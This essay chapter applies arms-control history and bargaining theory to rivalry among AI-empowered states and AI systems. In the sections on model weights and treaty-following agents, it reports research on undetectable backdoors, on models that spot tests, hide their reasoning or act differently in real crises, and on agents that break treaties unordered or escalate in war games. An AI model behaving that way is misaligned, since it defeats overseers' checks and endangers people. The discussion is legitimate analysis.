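Arming raises the same puzzle as war, because rivals could in principle agree on the outcome that their arming would produce and save the money. They seldom do, and in 2016 states spent about $2.7 trillion, or 2.2 percent of world output, on their armed forces. The usual explanation is that states fear secret cheating. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) consider this incomplete, because it doesn't explain why states refuse to dispel the fear by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time.

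In this model, inspection must be likely enough to catch cheating that cheating brings no gain. But it must not reveal so much that the inspecting side would rather attack, or build up its own forces, than keep the deal.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the two can clash. Suppose A and B again divide a prize worth 1, and B could secretly build new weapons. If B succeeds, it ends up with 0.60. If A catches it first, B ends up with 0.20. If the deal gives B 0.40, B does better on average by cheating unless inspectors would catch it at least half the time.

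That deal leaves A with 0.60. Without inspections, attacking B is worth 0.50 to A, so A keeps the deal. But A also learns from inspections where B is weak, which makes an attack more valuable. Suppose inspectors catch half of all cheating. If the inspections raise the value of an attack by only 0.05, A still prefers the deal. If they raise it by 0.20, an attack is worth 0.70, more than the deal, so B should refuse them. B could offer A 0.70 to keep the peace, but B would then have only 0.30 left and more reason to cheat. Inspectors would have to catch three quarters of all cheating to deter it. If the increase in an attack's value is proportional to the share of cheating caught, an attack would then be worth 0.80, which is again more than A's share. In this case no level of inspection and no division of the prize satisfies both sides.

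The trouble comes from what inspectors learn besides compliance. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspectors learned only whether B was complying, some deal would always be possible, even if B could quickly build a decisive weapon. With perfect detection, A would see any cheating at once and could respond as it would have without the deal, so a cheating B would be no better off than with no deal. This is encouraging for AI, where the temptation to cheat could be enormous, provided that someone finds a way to check compliance without revealing anything else.

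How much inspectors learn by accident depends on what they are counting. Plants that produce nuclear material are large, few and slow. Turning the material into a warhead is quick and could be done at many military bases, so a ban on that step would require far more intrusive visits. The size of the limit also matters. A country allowed a hundred warheads gains little from hiding one more, so inspectors can tolerate missing one, but a limit of zero requires inspections thorough enough to find a single warhead.

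### Refusing inspectors with nothing to hide

Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. In 2003 the United States invaded, largely to end programmes that no longer existed. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on work by Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam Hussein obstructed inspectors to protect himself. The security office that had concealed the weapons also guarded his life, and he lived in the palaces that were big enough to hide a weapons programme. His fear of inspectors was reasonable, since the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow him.

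Coe and Vaynman go further and say that without this danger, Iraq would have accepted full inspection and avoided the war. This claim is harder to establish. Their evidence that inspectors could have proved the weapons' absence comes from the Iraq Survey Group, which did so after the invasion, while the country was occupied. A government that wanted Saddam gone also might not have been satisfied with disarming him.

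Between the world wars, Britain refused inspectors because it was weaker than it looked. Its Admiralty feared that they would discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen, and the First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of "the bareness of the cupboard". France might then have stopped trusting Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. The great powers limited large warships until the mid-1930s without inspectors, because a battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and spies or newspapers would report it. Limits on aircraft and armies would have been harder to check without inspectors, because a civilian factory could switch to making bombers and conscription could fill an army's ranks quickly.

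During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union followed a similar pattern and mostly limited weapons that they could count from satellites. The three arms races that Coe and Vaynman examine together account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries, so the trade-off is important. But we can't tell from three cases how much of this spending inspection would have saved if it had been safe.

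### Counting missiles, 1987 to 2019

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Satellites could not reliably count these missiles because their launchers could move at night. In the early 1980s the United States had proposed inspections anywhere and at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised that they did not want Soviet inspectors in their most sensitive factories either.

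A later American proposal limited this kind of inspection to one production site, where a sensor could detect whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders also decided that their generals were mainly hiding waste and incompetence. Coe and Vaynman argue that these changes made the treaty possible by making inspection seem less dangerous to both sides.

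Each side declared its missile sites, 31 for the United States and 133 for the Soviet Union, and inspectors spent the first 90 days checking the lists. They then watched the owners destroy the missiles. In *The INF Treaty*, Lajoie describes leading Americans to the first destruction in the Soviet Union, where they took measurements through the open ends of a canister to confirm that it held an SS-20. By May 1991 the two sides had destroyed 846 American and 1,846 Soviet missiles, according to the State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001). Up to 30 foreign inspectors kept permanent watch at a plant in each country. Each side could also make 20 short-notice visits a year at first, and 10 a year by the end. Over 13 years the Americans carried out 851 inspections and the Soviet Union and its successors 540.

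The ban had no end date, but the inspections stopped on 31 May 2001. The Congressional Research Service (2019) records that the United States first judged Russia to be in violation in 2014, over a cruise missile known as the 9M729. Equipo Nizkor's *U.S. Withdrawal from the INF Treaty on August 2, 2019* (2019), a copy of the official American statement, dates the violations to at least the mid-2000s. The United States also objected that the treaty left China free to build the banned missiles, and it withdrew in August 2019. Liang (2025) reports in *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium* that Russia dropped its own moratorium on deploying them six years later.

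Russia cheated after the inspectors had gone home, but even if they had stayed, they might have missed a new missile built outside the old sites and the one factory they could visit. The five years after 2014 offer a more useful lesson. The United States had detected the violation without any inspectors, and it still found no way to make Russia destroy the missile.

### Germany after 1919

Allied inspectors had far greater powers in Germany after the First World War. The Treaty of Versailles restricted the German army, abolished the air force, and entitled control commissions to visit any place in the country at German expense. According to Time's *Momentous Transition*, some 200 Allied officers patrolled garrisons, forts and dye factories for seven years.

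Germans resisted from the start. The State Department's *Inter-Allied Commissions of Control*, an annotated text of these clauses, notes that the people who held war material did not cooperate. The Auckland Star's *Arms in Germany* (1925) summarised a commission report that described obstruction, secret stocks of arms and military training for the young. *Germany's Obligations*, a 1933 newspaper item, added findings that had been secret since 1927, including a militarised police force and forbidden fortifications. Germany also did military work in the Soviet Union, where the inspectors had no right to go. Its army trained fighter pilots there from 1926, ran a poison gas test site from 1928 and opened a tank school near Kazan in 1929.

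Yet the inspectors saw a good deal, since much of what we know about the early cheating comes from their reports. Coe and Vaynman found that British and French officials thought the supervision had worked, and that the British worried about losing sight of Germany as inspections wound down. The Allies withdrew the military commission in January 1927, before Germany's largest rearmament.

The Allies lacked a common will to act on what they knew. Tanner (1992), in *From Versailles to Baghdad*, concludes that controlling German arms divided the Allies and destabilised the post-war order. He also argues that such limits cannot grow into lasting agreements because victors impose them by force. Germany had few reasons to want the limits to survive, whereas each side in the INF treaty got to watch the other's missiles being destroyed. AI parties that inspect a defeated or much weaker rival should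 expect a result closer to the German case than to the INF treaty.

### Inspecting AI from the outside

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, study how civilian uses of a technology affect agreements to limit its military use. Inspection is hardest when military and civilian uses look alike and the technology is everywhere, because inspectors then need to see more and will come across more unrelated secrets. Both are true of AI. Satellites can easily spot a large data centre, but their images cannot show whether the computers inside are designing medicines or planning a cyberattack.

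The Biological Weapons Convention shows the danger of leaving inspection out. According to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), the convention relied on states to report on themselves, and a secret Soviet weapons programme went undetected until defectors exposed it. The United States later rejected a proposed method of verification, partly to protect commercial secrets. An article in War on the Rocks describes a further difficulty for AI. Some nuclear agreements rested on both sides accepting that they would remain vulnerable to each other, but rivals have no such reason for restraint in a race that might give the winner a lasting monopoly.

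### Programs that can read each other

AI systems might make up for this by letting rivals examine the decision-maker itself. An AI system is a file, so its owner could let a rival read it or run a copy, whereas a government can't let inspectors read its leader's mind. A system that acts for itself could do the same if it controlled its own file.

The game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz worked out in *Program Equilibrium* (2004) what players could achieve if each could read the other's code. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, two parties each choose whether to attack or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 3. If only one attacks, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both attack, each gets 1. Attacking is better whatever the other side does, so two players who can't read each other's code both attack and get 1 each.

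Each party could instead hand its decision to a program that reads the rival's program before choosing. Suppose A submits a program that holds back if the other program is identical to it and attacks otherwise. B does best by submitting the same program, in which case both hold back and get 3. If B submits anything else, A's program attacks and B gets at most 1. Neither side can gain by switching programs, so this is what Tennenholtz calls a program equilibrium. It requires no second round for retaliation and no outside enforcer, so it would keep Fearon's two gunslingers from shooting each other.

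The rule is brittle because two programs that differ by a single space would attack each other. Caspar Oesterheld suggested a sturdier program in *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019). With a small probability, say 5 percent, it holds back without running a simulation. Otherwise, it simulates how the rival's program would respond to it and copies that response. Two such programs always hold back, because the chain of simulations eventually reaches one that holds back without simulating further. A rival that always attacks gets 1.2 on average, compared with the 3 it could have had by holding back.

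Readable code makes peace possible but does not guarantee it. Two programs that always attack are also in equilibrium, as are many pairs that keep the peace on terms that favor one side. The parties still have to settle on one equilibrium.

In Tennenholtz's model, the players know each other's strength. Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton let players keep their strength private in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (2022). In their model, a program can prove a private fact about its owner, but only to a rival program that will use the fact in an agreed way. They prove that under certain conditions such programs can avoid all wasteful conflict without a mediator.

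The earlier example of B's hidden costs shows why the condition matters. A fight would cost B either 0.05 or 0.30, and A, not knowing which, demanded 0.90 and had to fight half the time. B could have proved its costs, but A would then have demanded the most B would accept, 0.65 or 0.90, leaving B no better off than if it had fought. Suppose instead that B's program reveals its costs only to a program that will then ask for 0.62 if they are low and 0.85 if they are high. A and B then never fight, and A gets 0.735 on average instead of 0.70. B gets 0.38 instead of 0.35 if its costs are low, and 0.15 instead of 0.10 if they are high.

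Inspection by a program might have helped Japan in 1904, when it could prove its strength only by revealing its war plan. A human negotiator can't forget a plan on request, but a program could read it on a sealed computer, report how likely it was to succeed, and then erase everything else. Both sides would have to trust the computer, and each owner would have to give up the power to overrule its program after seeing the result.

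### What a model's weights do not show

These results are about programs that another program can reliably analyse or simulate. A language model's behaviour comes from its weights, the billions of numbers that developers adjust in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, but nobody can yet work out from them alone what it would do in every crisis. Researchers can locate some of the concepts that models represent internally, but they are far from being able to prove that a model would never strike first.

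A dishonest developer could make inspection even harder. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed that a developer can give certain simple networks a hidden trigger that changes their output. Under common cryptographic assumptions, no practical examination of the weights and training data would reveal the trigger. The proof does not cover large language models, but no known method can rule out such a trigger in them.

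Handing over the weights also runs into the second of Coe and Vaynman's limits. A rival could use the model as its own, search for inputs that make it fail, or rehearse a negotiation with it thousands of times to find the worst offer it would accept. At present, full access to the weights would therefore help an attacker much more than it would help an inspector.

Parties could instead run copies of each other's systems through simulated crises, on a sealed computer that reports only an agreed result. This gives away less, but *Treaty-Following AI*, an article on binding AI agents to international agreements, points out that models sometimes recognise a test and change their behaviour. Reading a model's reasoning may not expose this. The article cites experiments in which models penalised during training for openly reasoning about misbehaviour learned to hide that reasoning. A system that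 can tell a simulation from a real crisis can hold back in the simulation and attack in the crisis, which would defeat both Oesterheld's program and a human examiner. A system might also pass without noticing the test, because the test ended too early. An examiner who had stopped Payne's war game after turn 18 would have passed GPT-5.2, which launched its nuclear attack on turn 19.

Even if rivals fully understood a model, it would reassure them only if they knew it was the one in charge. Its owner could show them a peaceful model and run another, or run the same model with different instructions. A digital fingerprint can prove that two files match, but not that no hidden data centre is running a different model. To rule that out, the parties would have to account for all powerful computers, which would again mean inspecting buildings full of other secrets. Chips that enforce agreed limits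 could reduce the number of inspections, and parties that trained a successor system together would at least know what had gone into it.

### Training a model to obey a treaty

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes building treaty compliance into the AI agents that act for states. Such an agent would follow its government's instructions unless doing so would breach a particular treaty. Before accepting a goal or taking a step, it would look for provisions that might apply, weigh the possible readings and, if necessary, consult the treaty tribunal's rulings. It would refuse to act if a breach was more likely than the treaty allowed.

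Part of the article's case for binding AI agents to treaties is that an agent loyal to its government but indifferent to law could make that government look dishonest. The agent might break a treaty without orders because it expects its government to benefit, and other states could not tell this from a violation the government had ordered. The article also cites experiments in which people behaved less honestly when they delegated a task to AI, and in which machines complied with requests to cheat far more often than humans did. If governments could bind their agents to a treaty, it argues, they could make believable promises with fewer intrusive inspections.

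The first legal hurdle is that international law does not clearly settle when a state is responsible for what its AI agent does. The standard commentary on state responsibility says that an act of state must involve some human action. An agent might exploit this gap by reasoning that the treaty does not bind it, because it never signed the treaty and is not legally part of the state. *Treaty-Following AI* argues that governments can close this loophole without making AI systems legal persons, by naming the agents in the treaty and accepting responsibility for whatever those agents do. Even if the law stayed unclear, a state whose agents broke the treaty would risk retaliation and the collapse of the deal.

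The technical hurdles are higher. Models can already argue law fairly well. In 2025, anonymous AI-written briefs earned average to superior scores in the Jessup competition, an international law contest for students, although judges found their substantive analysis weak. But a model that argues well about a treaty may still not obey it, or may obey it only in tests. Its written reasoning may not be what produced its answer. The legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis found that models could describe the correct way to identify customary international law and then fail to use it. Training on human feedback also teaches models to tell users what they want to hear, so each agent may come to interpret the treaty in ways that suit its own government.

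According to the article, the parties may not need to know how an agent reasons. They could question it until they were satisfied that it reached acceptable conclusions, much as people assess human judges by the consistency of their rulings. Independent human experts would have the final say on interpretation. The article says that current agents are too brittle for this scheme, but that more capable ones should make it practical.

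As a judge, however, I might behave differently when I was being examined, or one of the litigants might secretly retrain me. Governments could publish the instructions they give their agents, but their rivals would still have to check that the agents were actually using them. The proposal is more convincing as a way for a government to control its own agents. A state that means to keep its promises would be less likely to break them by accident, even if its rivals remained suspicious.

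Honest governments with well-trained agents could still quarrel over what their treaty requires. If each agent interprets an unclear clause slightly in its own side's favour, both can follow the treaty as they understand it while each government accuses the other of cheating.

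## Settling disputes and keeping a truce

Two parties that disagree over what their treaty requires need a way to settle the dispute without fighting. Usually many settlements would suit both better than a fight, and an arbiter or a conference can pick one. In the worked example of bargaining, any split that gave A between 0.50 and 0.75 would have kept the peace. If an arbiter names 0.60, B can accept that figure without seeming to give in to A. Seeming to give in might encourage A to demand more. A hearing also gives both sides time to discover a mistake. If one side refuses to take part, its allies and its own people can see that it preferred to fight.

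### Athens and Sparta

In the winter of 446–445 BC, Athens and Sparta, each the leader of a large alliance, agreed to a thirty-year peace, which lasted about fourteen years. The treaty required them to submit their disputes to legal settlement and let each side keep what it held in the meantime, according to a speech by the Athenian leader Pericles in Thucydides' *History of the Peloponnesian War*.

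By 432 BC Athens was besieging the city of Potidaea and had shut Megara, a Spartan ally, out of its markets and harbours. Sparta demanded that Athens end the siege and lift the ban. Pericles told the Athenians that if they gave way under threat, even over something as small as the ban on Megara, they would immediately face a greater demand. On his advice they rejected the demands but offered to settle the complaints by the method set out in their treaty. The Spartan envoys went home and, as Thucydides notes, did not come back, and war began the next spring.

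In the recorded lecture *The Peloponnesian War, Part I*, the historian Donald Kagan (2008) argues that the arbitration clause was the one that could have prevented the war. An older view is that the growth of Athenian power, and Sparta's fear of it, made war inevitable. If so, Sparta had little to gain from a ruling on Megara, because no arbiter could have ordered Athens to stop growing.

We also know of no agreement about who would judge disputes under the clause, and few candidates were both important and neutral. The oracle at Delphi, which Greeks sometimes asked to rule on disputes, had reportedly promised Sparta its help. A later treaty between Sparta and Argos, also recorded by Thucydides, let quarrelling allies turn to any third state that both thought impartial, but this only helps if they can agree on one.

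The rule that each side kept what it held was another weakness, since a long hearing would have left the siege and the ban in place. Corinth, another Spartan ally, had similarly complained that its enemy Corcyra offered arbitration only after besieging the disputed city. In Thucydides, the Corinthians argue that such an offer earns no credit when it comes from a party already "safe in a commanding position". An AI system that proposed arbitration after seizing a rival's data centre would likewise deserve no credit for the offer.

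Thucydides reports that the Spartans came to feel they had been wrong to refuse arbitration and had deserved their defeats in the first ten years of war. After a truce, Athens refused several Spartan offers of arbitration. The Spartans concluded that the Athenians were now in the wrong and went back to war eagerly. The clause therefore affected how willingly people fought, but only years after it might have prevented the fighting. The prospect of feeling guilty years later would not deter an AI system that expected to win within days, and a system might not feel guilt at all.

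### The Concert of Europe

The powers that defeated Napoleon relied on meetings instead. In November 1815 Britain, Austria, Russia and Prussia promised to meet periodically to discuss the peace of Europe, and in 1818 they admitted France. This arrangement, known as the Concert of Europe, had no permanent staff and almost no written procedure. *The Concert of Europe and Great-Power Governance Today* (Lascurettes, 2017) describes it as a set of mostly informal rules under which the great powers alone would manage the continent, none of them would change its borders without consulting the others, and they would meet in a crisis. They also favoured conservative monarchies over revolutionary governments, though they disagreed about how far to take this.

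Historians who count both conferences of ambassadors and congresses of leading ministers list 26 meetings. The great powers did not fight each other until the Crimean War began in 1853, and no European state disappeared between 1815 and 1859. The powers also took care not to humiliate one another. For example, they would not invite a small state to a conference if it was an enemy of one of them.

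The conference that opened in London in 1830 shows how the system worked. Belgium had broken away from the Dutch king. Austria, Prussia and Russia wanted to restore his rule, France sympathised with the rebels, and Britain feared that France would take part of the country. The powers eventually settled on an independent and neutral Belgium, which was not the first choice of any of them but kept the country from going to a rival.

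In 1853 the same method failed. Russia claimed a right to protect Orthodox Christians in the Ottoman Empire, and diplomats from the other four powers drafted a compromise at Vienna. Russia accepted it, but the Ottoman government, which had not taken part in the drafting, insisted on changes. A leaked Russian document then showed that Russia interpreted the text as granting most of its original demands, and Britain and France withdrew their support. The conference had not settled what its text meant, and it had left out a party that could start a war by refusing.

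Athens and Sparta had made a binding promise to arbitrate, but they had no regular meetings and no powerful outsider to broker a deal. The Concert's members had promised very little, but they met often, and in most crises some of them had no direct claim and could press the others to compromise. Neither arrangement had a court with authority over its members, as the American states later did. The comparison suggests that a habit of meeting can do more to keep the peace than a written duty to arbitrate, but the circumstances also differed greatly. Europe's rulers in 1815 had just come through more than twenty years of war, and most feared revolution at home more than they feared each other.

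Some historians doubt that the Concert caused the peace. Dan Lindley calls them "Concert pessimists" because they credit the peace to diplomats skilled at power politics. In *Defensive realism and the Concert of Europe*, Rendall (2006) examined four of the worst crises between 1814 and 1848. He found that the balance of power did much to restrain Russia, Prussia and especially France. He also found that all three passed up gains that greedier governments might have tried for.

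Rendall's most striking example predates the Concert. In late 1814 Russia and Prussia were at odds with Austria, Britain and France over Poland and Saxony. Prussia was willing to fight on Russia's side, British troops were still fighting the United States, and Britain had not yet committed to helping Austria. Rendall thinks it unclear which side would have won, and he rates the chances of Russia and Prussia about as high as those of Germany's Triple Alliance a century later. The tsar still looked for a compromise, a year before anyone had promised to hold regular meetings, so the Concert can't have caused his caution. Similar caution may explain much of what the powers achieved later.

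Lascurettes replies to the sceptics that leaders spoke and acted very differently than they would have under a pure balance of power, and that they solved the kinds of problems that had led to war in the eighteenth century. Both views could be partly right, since a conference gives cautious governments a way to act on their caution. But if Rendall is right, a standing conference among reckless AI systems would achieve little, and developers would do more for peace by training systems that don't gamble on war.

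### What makes a ceasefire last

Researchers need many more cases to separate the effect of an agreement from the character of its signatories. In *Scraps of Paper?* (2003), Page Fortna compared what happened after 48 ceasefires in wars between states from 1946 to the late 1990s. Her book *Peace Time* (2004) added histories of the truces between Israel and Syria and between India and Pakistan.

Fortna used hazard analysis, a statistical method that estimates the risk that a peace which has survived so far will collapse in the next period. This lets her include ceasefires that were still holding when the study ended, whose full length was unknown. Small differences in this risk add up over time. A truce with a 10 percent chance of collapse each year has about a 35 percent chance of surviving a decade. If a better agreement cuts the yearly risk to 5 percent, the chance of survival rises to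 about 60 percent.

Peace tended to last longer under stronger agreements. The features that helped included demilitarised zones, joint commissions for settling disputes, explicit guarantees from outside powers, and peacekeepers or monitors. Fortna argues that these measures change incentives, reduce uncertainty about intentions and keep accidents under control. An army that has to cross a demilitarised zone gives warning of an attack and gains less from surprise. If a shell lands on the wrong side of the line, monitors can establish who fired it, and a joint commission can deal with the incident before anyone retaliates. An outside guarantee gives a deliberate attacker more to lose.

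Fortna finds that strong agreements are linked to lasting peace even when she compares ceasefires that had similar prospects to begin with. This comparison matters because enemies might write elaborate agreements only when they already mean to keep the peace, which would make the agreement a sign of good prospects and not a cause of them. She controls for how decisive the victory was, how heavy the war's losses were, the two sides' relative strength, and other conditions that make renewed war more or less likely. She also did not find that strong agreements clustered in the cases where peace was easiest to keep.

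This evidence is good but not conclusive. No control variable measures what leaders privately intended, and with only 48 cases it is hard to separate the effects of features that often appear in the same agreement. Suzanne Werner and Amy Yuen used similar data in *Making and Keeping Peace* (2005) and found that ceasefires reached under outside pressure were more likely to break down. They argue that such a truce stops the fighting before the two sides agree about who would win, so the side that got worse terms may expect to do better by fighting again.

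Several of these features have plausible counterparts among AI systems. Parties could agree to keep their software out of one another's power grids and satellite controls, so that any intrusion there would serve as a warning, as troops in a demilitarised zone do. A joint commission could trace the source of a cyberattack, and the players in Payne's war games could have reported their accidental escalations to one.

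Speed is the main difficulty. A border commission can take a week to investigate a stray shell because neither army will win the war in that time. If AI systems can strike and strike back within seconds, the parties would need to agree on a delay before any retaliation. A party can safely wait only if it would survive a first strike, and the states in Fortna's sample had all survived a war.

### Two ideas of a fair deal

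Ceasefire commissions deal with parties that have already agreed on terms. AI systems may fail to reach terms even if both sides want a deal and neither hides anything. According to Torges, one reason is that they may have incompatible standards for an acceptable agreement.

He illustrates this with a game called Bach or Stravinsky. Two friends, A and B, want to go to a concert together but prefer different composers, and each must choose without knowing the other's choice. Suppose that going to Stravinsky together is worth 4 to A and 1 to B, that going to Bach together is worth 2 to each, and that going alone is worth nothing. A system that judges deals by their total benefit will choose Stravinsky, while one that judges them by equality will choose Bach. If one friend is represented by each system, they will go to different concerts and get nothing, even though both systems chose reasonably.

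Game theory doesn't offer the friends a good solution either. If neither has reason to defer, the only equilibrium that doesn't favour one of them is for each to choose at random. A picks Stravinsky two thirds of the time and B picks it one third of the time, so they miss each other in five cases out of nine. A then gets 1.33 on average and B gets 0.67, and each would do better by joining the other to hear the composer they like less.

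A public coin toss would do much better. If both follow the same coin, they always meet, and on average A gets 3 and B gets 1.5. An arbiter or a conference can also point both sides to one outcome, as the performance contest between the three Claude agents did. But B may think a fair coin should favour Bach, since A gains more from Stravinsky than B does from either concert. Torges calls this "incompatibility problems all the way down", because any rule for choosing a rule also favours someone.

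A party that accepts anything better than war will receive only offers that are barely better than war. A policy of rejecting unfair offers protects it, though refusing a poor offer may seem irrational when the alternative is war. AI systems could acquire such a policy through training, by imitating people, or because their owners install it. The policy becomes dangerous when the other side has a different idea of fairness and doesn't realise that its offer is insulting.

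Similarly, people raised in different societies make different offers in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and both get nothing if the other refuses. Torges cites a study by Joseph Henrich and colleagues in which average offers by Western students were usually between 42 and 48 percent, while those in fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25 to 57 percent. Other research has found that players cooperate less with people from other cultures than with people from their own. Torges considers this weak evidence, because people may just distrust strangers.

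The other problem Torges describes is incompatible prior beliefs. Suppose A threatens to do B damage worth 0.30 unless B gives up 0.12. B should give in only if it thinks there is more than a 40 percent chance that A will carry out the threat. In training, A met opponents that usually believed threats, so it expects B to put the chance at 70 percent. B met mostly bluffers and puts it at 20 percent. A makes the threat, B refuses, and A must either carry it out or show that its threats are empty.

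Before release, developers could reduce both problems by training their systems against each other, giving human trainers common instructions about bargaining, or agreeing on a shared procedure for high-stakes negotiations. Torges points out that such agreements are largely self-enforcing, because nobody gains by departing from them alone. But they favour whoever moves first. If developers had to show that every new system was compatible with those already in use, the first developer would set the standard for the others, and rivals would have another reason to race.

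### Giving rivals something harmless to threaten

Some negotiations will fail, and parties can prepare by making failure less destructive. *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (Tobias Baumann, 2018) proposes that an owner add a *surrogate goal*, a concern for something worthless, to an AI system's goals so that rivals will threaten that instead of something valuable.

Suppose B owns a data centre worth 10, and A threatens to destroy it unless B hands over computing time worth 4. A would lose 1 by carrying out the threat. B's negotiating system gives in 70 percent of the time, and whenever it refuses, A destroys the data centre. On average, B loses 5.8 and A gains 2.5.

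Now suppose B changes its negotiating system to value a row of scrapped computers as much as the data centre, and to give in equally often to threats against either. A would lose only 0.5 by destroying the scrap, so it threatens the scrap instead. B still hands over the computing time in 70 percent of cases, but when it refuses, it now loses nothing of value. B's average loss falls to 2.8, and A's average gain rises slightly, to 2.65.

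Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer developed a general theory of such changes in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2021). They study owners who leave a negotiation to representatives, such as AI systems, and cannot predict how the representatives will play. A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change in the representatives' instructions that leaves no owner worse off, however the representatives would have played without it. In the example, B is better off whenever its system refuses, and A loses nothing whether B's system refuses or gives in. This is true whether B's system gives in 70 percent of the time or 10 percent, so the owners don't have to agree on who would have won the argument.

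The guarantee depends on the representatives treating the new situation just like the old one. If B's system defended the scrap less stubbornly than the data centre, A would make more threats and B could end up worse off. If it defended the scrap more stubbornly, A would go back to threatening the data centre. A must also believe that B's system cares about the scrap, which is hard to verify because a model's goals are difficult to inspect. The improvement also covers only threats that rivals would have made anyway, and some governments that would hesitate to threaten a hospital might threaten a pile of scrap quite often.

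Parties may also disagree about which safe improvement to adopt, since some help one side more than the other. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), by Anthony DiGiovanni, Jesse Clifton and Nicolas Macé, studies this problem for programs that can read each other's code. The programs first compute what they would do by default, then renegotiate if the result is wasteful. Under fairly mild assumptions about the players' beliefs, each player prefers a program that guarantees everyone at least what they would get from the efficient deal that is worst for them. In the concert game, A would get at least 2 and B at least 1, instead of nothing. The paper also proves that renegotiation cannot guarantee more than this, so the players can still disagree over who gets the rest.

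### Deals under shared ignorance

That quarrel may be easier to settle before anyone knows which side a given rule will favour. Torges thinks today's developers are better placed to agree than more far-sighted successors would be, because they can see the danger of conflict much more clearly than who would gain from a particular arrangement. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) applies similar reasoning to the division of power. It compares an early deal to house insurance, which has to be bought before a fire.

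In its main example, the United States and China each have an even chance of gaining enough power to overrule the other. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Both governments value each tenfold increase in resources equally, so a rise from 10 units to 100 is worth as much to them as a rise from 100 to 1,000. The gamble is therefore worth the same to each of them as a guaranteed 100 units, while an agreement to share equally would give each 5,000.

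A government would reject the equal split if its chance of winning rose above about 92 percent, and at 95 percent it would want at least 6,310 units. Some other division would still suit both sides, but the weaker one would have to accept less, and the total gain from a deal would shrink. In theory, then, both should prefer to sign as early as possible.

The size of the gain depends on how much the parties dislike risk. For a party that valued every unit equally, the gamble would average 5,000.5 units, slightly more than the deal. Torges expects AI systems to be more sensitive to such large quantities than people are, so a system acting for itself might have little reason to agree to an early split except to avoid the damage of a fight. Governments and companies seem more likely to want the insurance, and they can also sign today.

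The strongest reason for waiting is that early signatories may not understand what they are giving away. When Russia distributed vouchers for shares in the national wealth in the 1990s, most people quickly sold theirs for very little, and a few insiders became enormously rich. A party that bargained away its claim to future resources might make the same mistake and have no way to recover. Forethought suggests safeguards such as limits on how much anyone can commit and an agreed way to cancel deals that were plainly unwise given what people knew at the time.

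Governments could also agree for a limited period and then renegotiate. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, which may have made it easier to sign when nobody knew what the continent's resources were worth. But a fixed end date gives each side a reason to race for a stronger position before talks reopen, and the new terms will reflect any advantage one has gained.

Another possibility is for the parties to agree only on general principles of exchange and leave the details to wiser successors, trusting them to interpret the principles fairly. Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested this in the discussion of Forethought and finm's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026), a summary of the same proposal. The risk is that the parties will interpret the principles differently, as members of the Concert of Europe did. Its founders never settled how far they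 would go to defend monarchies against revolution, and the British and Austrian foreign ministers each probably believed in 1815 that his own interpretation had prevailed. When revolutions broke out in 1820, Austria, Prussia and Russia claimed a general right to suppress them. Britain rejected that claim, and the two sides never resolved their disagreement.

An agreement on principles would therefore still need an arbiter to interpret them, and both sides would have to choose the arbiter before they knew which side it would favour. Even then, the uncertainty that makes an early deal attractive will not last. Once one side becomes confident that it could take everything, it has less reason to accept the arbiter's ruling or the share it agreed to.

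## Shifts in power: when a growing rival cannot promise restraint

Fearon explained that a party that expects to fall behind may decide to fight early because its rival cannot credibly promise to limit its later demands. Powell worked out how large and fast a shift in power must be to cause a war. The parties in this section are mostly states that draw their strength from AI, but the same reasoning applies to companies and AI systems that act for themselves.

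### How fast is too fast

Suppose that every year A and B divide a prize worth 1. A would win a war this year with probability p, but from next year on its probability of winning falls to p′. The winner of a war keeps the whole prize every year from then on, but the war permanently destroys a share c of it. Both sides value next year's prize at a fraction d of this year's, so a prize of 1 a year is worth 1/(1 − d) in total.

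If A fights now, it can expect p(1 − c)/(1 − d). If it waits, the most it can get this year is the whole prize. From next year B will offer only just enough to keep A from fighting, which is worth p′(1 − c)/(1 − d), and A discounts that by d because it starts a year later. A attacks if fighting is worth more than waiting:

p(1 − c)/(1 − d) > 1 + d·p′(1 − c)/(1 − d)

Multiplying by 1 − d and rearranging gives a simpler condition:

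(1 − c)(p − d·p′) > 1 − d

Suppose war destroys a fifth of the prize (c = 0.2) and d is 0.9. If A's chance of winning will fall from 0.70 to 0.30 within a year, the left side is 0.344 and the right side is 0.10, so A attacks. To prevent the attack, B would have to hand over 3.44 years' worth of the prize at once, but only one year's worth is available. If A's chance will fall only to 0.65, the left side is 0.092 and the peace holds, because B can satisfy A with 92 percent of this year's prize.

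The larger fall need not cause a war if it is spread over eight years. If A weakens by 0.05 a year, the share of the prize it needs to keep the peace drops from 92 percent in the first year to 64 percent in the eighth, and then to 24 percent. A ends up as weak as it would have been after the sudden fall, but B can compensate it along the way.

More frequent negotiation doesn't solve the problem. If the two sides renegotiated every week, A would lose less strength between rounds, but B would have only a week's worth of the prize to offer. When the sides are more patient, smaller declines lead to war. With d at 0.99, even the fall from 0.70 to 0.65 does, because the left side is 0.045 and the right side is 0.01. An AI system that cared about the distant future almost as much as the present might therefore fight over a decline that a human government would tolerate.

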